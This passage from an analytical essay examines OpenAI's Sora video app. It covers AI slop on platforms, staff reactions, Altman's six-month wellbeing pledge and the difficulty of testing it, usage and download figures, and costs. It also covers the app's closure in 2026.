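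Such videos also draw a large audience. Kapwing found 278 YouTube channels that posted nothing but slop and had a total of 63 billion views by October 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube's AI Slop Problem And How Marketers Can Compete*. The Sora app was at most weeks old by then, so nearly all of those views must have gone to videos from other sources.

How far AI video crowds out human work also depends on whether platforms recommend it. Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling 'AI Slop' Top a Priority in 2026* (2026) reported that YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had made fighting slop a priority for the year. According to *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026), by August Snapchat had announced that its Spotlight feed would stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos, and Pinterest had given users a way to see less AI content. By contrast, Li and Banks note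 that Facebook's vice president of product said Facebook treats slop the same as human-made content.

### OpenAI's mission and Altman's reply

OpenAI says its mission is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work, for the benefit of all humanity. A widely shared post on X contrasted Altman's recent talk of raising trillions of dollars to cure cancer with the launch of "AI slop videos". Cal Newport argued in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that if the company still expected its technology to run large parts of the economy soon, it would not be trying to "make a quick buck" from adverts beside fake videos of historical figures.

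Newport's inference is weak. OpenAI said at the time that it planned to charge for extra videos, and a company that expects to build extremely expensive systems has good reason to seek income along the way. Altman said much the same in his reply to the post, which Platformer reported. He wrote that OpenAI needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that almost all of its research effort still went into AGI. He added that it was nice to show people new technology, make them smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need".

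The need for money explains why OpenAI wanted a popular product, but not why that product should be a video feed. It would equally justify a feed that maximizes engagement, an outcome Altman himself had said should be avoided. The argument also depends on the app bringing in more than it used up. Video generation uses the same scarce computing power that the research needs, and OpenAI eventually moved that power to coding, business and agent products, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

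The Sora team had better reasons for the work, which connected video to OpenAI's larger aims. In its launch post, OpenAI presented Sora 2 as progress towards models that can simulate the physical world. Team members also told Sequoia Capital in an interview that early release would let society develop norms before digital copies of people were "running around in Sora, doing tasks and reporting back". Neither reason depends on an endless feed, and the team's later move to world models for robotics suggests that the research could continue without one.

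### What staff and former staff said

Some employees voiced doubts in public. John Hallman, a researcher who works on training OpenAI's models, wrote on X that "AI-based feeds are scary", as quoted in KnowTechie's *OpenAI staff raises concerns over company's social media push*. He admitted some concern about the release but praised the Sora team's work to make the experience positive. Boaz Barak, another OpenAI researcher, was also both worried and excited. The technology impressed him, but he thought it was too early for the company to congratulate itself on avoiding the problems of other social apps and deepfakes.

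Both men's remarks were personal and mixed, and neither called for OpenAI to withdraw the app. There was no petition or organized protest, and Roon, also inside the company, defended short video. Barak's comment is the more pointed of the two because OpenAI was already presenting its feed as an answer to the failures of earlier platforms before anyone could know how it would turn out.

NPR interviewed three former employees, none of whom was surprised that OpenAI had launched a social app while investors were pressing for another success like ChatGPT. One thought the fear that safety protections would weaken over time was legitimate, because companies competing over AI video "will bend the rules to stay competitive". Another, a former engineer, called the release the right business decision even if it helped destroy people's shared sense of reality. The engineer argued that someone else would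 have released such an app anyway. That may be true of the technology, since Meta had announced Vibes days before, but it is a weak justification for any particular design. OpenAI declined to comment.

Concern later grew inside OpenAI that the low-quality videos people were making to attract engagement could damage the company's brand, according to The Decoder's summary of the Wall Street Journal's account. OpenAI had reserved the right to remove engagement bait from the feed, so either its filters missed a lot of it or many of the videos causing concern were within the rules.

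## The wellbeing promise, falling use and the closure of the app

When OpenAI launched Sora, Altman wrote that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without the app. If they did not, OpenAI would make "significant changes", and if it could not fix the problem, it "would discontinue offering the service".

Altman also listed "periodic checks" on users' mood and wellbeing among the safeguards OpenAI already had in place. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's launch post promised regular polls about wellbeing and ways for users to change what the feed showed them. Such a poll could identify someone who felt worse that week and direct them to the feed controls. The six-month test applied to the whole app. Poll answers could have contributed to it, but Altman did not say they would.

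OpenAI does not appear to have published any poll questions or results, and it is unclear whether users ever saw a poll. The wording would have mattered a great deal, because answers to "How do you feel today?" could reflect a bad night's sleep as easily as the effect of the feed. A question such as "Are you glad you used Sora this week?" would come closer to what Altman promised to find out.

Ryan Lowe, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, asked the company at launch to publish its data on user satisfaction over time. Altman's principles had made Lowe more optimistic, provided OpenAI followed through on them. He thought market forces prevented most social media companies from keeping promises like these, but that OpenAI might keep its own for a while because Sora was a side business. Mowshowitz predicted that OpenAI would run a survey after six months, hide the results if they were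 bad and learn never to ask again. He recalled that Elon Musk had once talked of maximizing "unregretted user minutes" on Twitter, and that the word "unregretted" had later disappeared.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI withheld a bad survey result. But outsiders cannot tell whether it withheld a survey or never ran one, so Lowe's request was a good one.

### Why the test is hard to apply

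Asking users after six months whether Sora has improved their lives is much too slow to guide a ranking system. Someone who watches 50 clips a day will have seen about 9,000 in that time, and one yes or no cannot show which clips helped. The product will also have changed by then, as Mowshowitz pointed out. To optimize for long-term satisfaction, OpenAI would have needed a quicker measure, such as whether people felt at the end of a session that they had spent the time well. It would also have needed evidence that this measure predicted their answers six months later, which would have taken at least six months to collect. Until then, the feed would have had to rely on views, likes and remixes.

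Users would also have had to judge how their lives would have gone without Sora. Rothman (2025), in *I Tried the Hot New AI Video App*, a Wall Street Journal column, wrote that Sora made him feel more creative than he had in a long while, and also "very, very lonely". He could be right about both feelings and still not know how lonely he would have been without the app. A comparison group would have helped, and Sora's invitation system made one easy to create. OpenAI could have chosen at random who got in first, then asked users and people still waiting the same questions a few weeks later. That would not have measured the effects of six months of use, but users would not have had to guess how they would have felt without the app.

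Altman's test also doesn't specify who counts as a user. Suppose 100 people join and 20 still use the app six months later. Of those 20, 15 feel better off for it, as do 20 of the 80 who left. Sora passes with 75% if OpenAI polls only current users, but fails with 35% if it polls everyone who joined. People who disliked Sora are the least likely to still be using it, so a poll inside the app would tend to miss them.

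The test is harsh in one respect. Many of the 65 people who don't feel better off may have tried Sora for a weekend and forgotten about it. They count against the app even though it did them no harm, because Altman's standard was that it should make users' lives better.

### How many people used Sora

The app grew quickly at first. PhoneArena reported that Bill Peebles, the head of Sora at OpenAI, wrote that it had reached a million downloads in under five days, faster than ChatGPT, despite the invitation system.

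Downloads peaked in November 2025, when OpenAI released an Android version. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* cites estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that downloads fell 32% in December and another 45% in January. Broderick and Bumas also used data from Appfigures, but their December total is a million higher.

| Month | Downloads in Neowin | Downloads in Broderick and Bumas |
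|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5 million | 2.7 million, including 30 September |
| November 2025 | 3.2 million | 3.3 million |
| December 2025 | 2.2 million | 3.2 million |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million | No figure |

Broderick and Bumas reached their December total by adding 1.5 million iPhone downloads to 1.7 million on Android. An Android figure of 0.7 million would make the two totals match, so there may be a misprint, or Appfigures may have revised its estimate. Either way, iPhone downloads fell from 1.9 million in November to 1.5 million in December, and January's total is far below both December totals. Sacra's investor research paper *Why Sora failed* puts February's downloads at about one million.

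Daily user counts are a better guide to an app's use than downloads, which can fall even when every existing user keeps using the app. The analytics firm Similarweb put Sora at one million daily users in November and 750,000 in December, according to Dailey in *OpenAI's Sora now sits at #71 in the US App Store*. The Wall Street Journal later reported that users peaked at about one million and fell to less than half that. The Decoder's summary calls them "users", but *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, specifies daily active users.

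That is why a much larger figure can also be right. Sora had 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026, compared with 7.8 million for its Chinese rival Kling AI, according to data from the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower cited in Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026). A monthly count includes everyone who opened the app during the month, even if they closed it after a minute and never came back.

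If 500,000 people opened Sora each day and 4.7 million opened it at some point in a 31-day month, the average monthly user opened it on about 3.3 days (500,000 × 31 ÷ 4.7 million). The daily count was reportedly below 500,000, so the real average was probably lower, though the two counts come from different sources and may not cover the same weeks.

The app had more than ten million downloads by the end of February, based on figures from Neowin and Sacra. Some people will have installed it on more than one device, but over half of those who tried Sora probably did not open it in March. If OpenAI had run its six-month test, the result could therefore have depended heavily on whether it asked people who had stopped using the app.

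### Thirteen minutes a day

Sensor Tower estimated that users averaged 13 minutes a day on Sora, compared with 90 on TikTok. Dailey dates the estimate to early December 2025. According to Ben's Bites' *OpenAI hopes the Disney deal boosts Sora*, the Financial Times published the comparison in an article about Sora's high costs and limited success. TheWrap's *TikTok Tops YouTube, Facebook in Key Viewing Metric* gives a higher TikTok figure of 107 minutes a day for American users, from another analytics firm, Apptopia. By either estimate, people spent roughly seven or eight times as long on TikTok as on Sora.

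OpenAI could have cited the 13 minutes as evidence that it was not optimizing for time spent, as it had said, but a dull app would produce the same number. If the feed had satisfied people quickly, many of them should have come back for a short visit most days. Sora's users seem to have returned on only about three days a month by March, and many stopped returning at all, which suggests that weak appeal was the main reason they spent so little time on the app.

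Restraint may still have contributed to the falling use. A feed tuned for viewing time might have kept more people. OpenAI could have tested this by giving such a feed to a random group of users, but it has not published any such comparison. The app also limited how much people could make. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that each clip took minutes to generate and that users got about five free clips a day.

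Ben Thompson had come to like Sora more a week after its launch, but he later lost enthusiasm for it. Dailey quotes him as saying that AI will keep improving but will never be human, "which is what humans want most of all".

An average is also a poor measure of compulsive use. If 5% of Sora's users had spent two hours a day on the app and everyone else about seven minutes, the average would still have been about 13 minutes. To find out whether the app was addictive for some people, OpenAI would have had to ask its heaviest users whether they wanted to cut down.

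### Why OpenAI closed the app

OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026, six days before the app's earliest users reached six months of use. Reece (2026), a blogger, noted that Altman's pledge was almost exactly six months old. He concluded that the app had been a distraction and too expensive to run, and thought OpenAI was right not to prolong it.

OpenAI did not say that Sora had failed Altman's test, though the timing invites that idea. The test was still possible after the announcement, because the app stayed open until 26 April and anyone who had joined by 26 October could have answered the question after a full six months.

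OpenAI said it was closing the app to concentrate its staff and computing power on fewer things, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*.

Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, according to the Wall Street Journal's report as summarized in *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Sacra estimates $15 million a day, or about $1.30 for every ten-second clip. Timing may explain part of the difference. Soon after launch, the Sora team reported almost seven million generations a day, which would have cost about $9 million a day at $1.30 each, and that cost would have fallen as people left.

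The app earned little compared with its losses. Neowin reports that users had spent $1.4 million in it by the end of January, which would cover less than a day and a half of losses even at the lower estimate. More of Sora's income came from ChatGPT subscriptions that included it, but many subscribers would presumably have paid for ChatGPT without it.

These costs made OpenAI's promise to favour creation expensive to keep. Generating a new clip takes far more computing power than showing an existing one, so OpenAI's costs rose each time the feed led a viewer to make a free video. A feed that kept people watching, with adverts between the clips, would have been cheaper to run and brought in more money. OpenAI closed Sora without adopting that model, but the app's finances would have pushed the company towards it if Sora had survived.

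OpenAI also had more profitable uses for its chips. Before the announcement, it reportedly moved Sora's computing power to a new model, code-named Spud, which it wanted for coding and business products. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, had told employees the previous week that the company was pausing all "side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. Axios added that closing Sora would remove a source of copyright and safety disputes before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report emphasizes competition from Anthropic most.

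In his first interview after the announcement, Altman compared the decision to OpenAI's choice around GPT-3, an early language model, to drop several projects that were going well, including robotics. He said that a few months earlier he had not expected the next generation of models and agents to be so important. "It's always about compute," he said, as quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*.

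If that is right, a more popular Sora might have closed too. Luminate's *Sayonara, Sora! Say Hello to Hollywood's Uncertain Future Licensing to AI Giants* argues that OpenAI could have built on Sora's base of about five million monthly users if it had been more patient, but doubts that even explosive growth would have changed the decision. Growth would also have increased the demand for chips. Falling use probably made Sora easier to give up, but it does not explain why OpenAI left video generation altogether instead of trying a better app.

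The closure also ended a deal with Disney, announced in December 2025, that OpenAI had hoped would revive interest in the app. Disney was to license more than 200 characters for AI videos, invest $1 billion in OpenAI and show selected Sora clips on its streaming service. A source told Axios that no money changed hands, and 404 Media reported that users never got to make anything with the characters. Altman said he had warned Disney's leaders beforehand, but *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that Disney had less than an hour's notice. The two companies were still discussing other ways to work together.

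Çelebi also writes that Altman closed Sora to avoid building the addictive features it would have needed to succeed commercially, but Altman's published words do not go that far. He said that putting Sora into ChatGPT, an idea OpenAI had discussed "before the compute crunch came", would have created incentives leading to "a bunch of decisions to win that we just didn't want to make", according to iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026). The remark suggests that he saw a conflict between competing for users and keeping the launch promises, but in the same interview he attributed the closure to computing power.

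### Altman's own experience with TikTok

Altman returned to the subject in *How to Start a Startup* (Morse, 2026), a 25 July episode of the podcast *Relentless*. He said he had made himself "get addicted to TikTok" while OpenAI was building Sora, to learn how it worked. He had planned to watch for about ten minutes before bed and thought he could control it, but one evening he watched for an hour, and one Saturday afternoon for three. According to *OpenAI奥特曼自曝沉迷短视频* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, he knew the habit was bad for him but enjoyed scrolling anyway. He cut down to five or ten minutes a night, then deleted TikTok.

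Constantin (2026) covered the interview in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, and claimed in the rest of the headline that OpenAI had killed Sora "for the same reason". The article's description instead attributes the closure to Sora using too much computing power, which matches what OpenAI and Altman had said since March. The timing also counts against the headline, because Altman got hooked on TikTok while OpenAI was preparing Sora, and the company launched the app anyway.

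His story is more useful for judging his launch promise to help people doomscroll if that was what they truly wanted. On that Saturday, TikTok gave him what he seemed to want, and he later wished it hadn't. A feed that took requests would have helped only if he had thought to ask it to stop him. By September, he was calling short-form video "dangerous", though not "inherently evil" (Kresak, 2026, *I wouldn't let my kids near that*).
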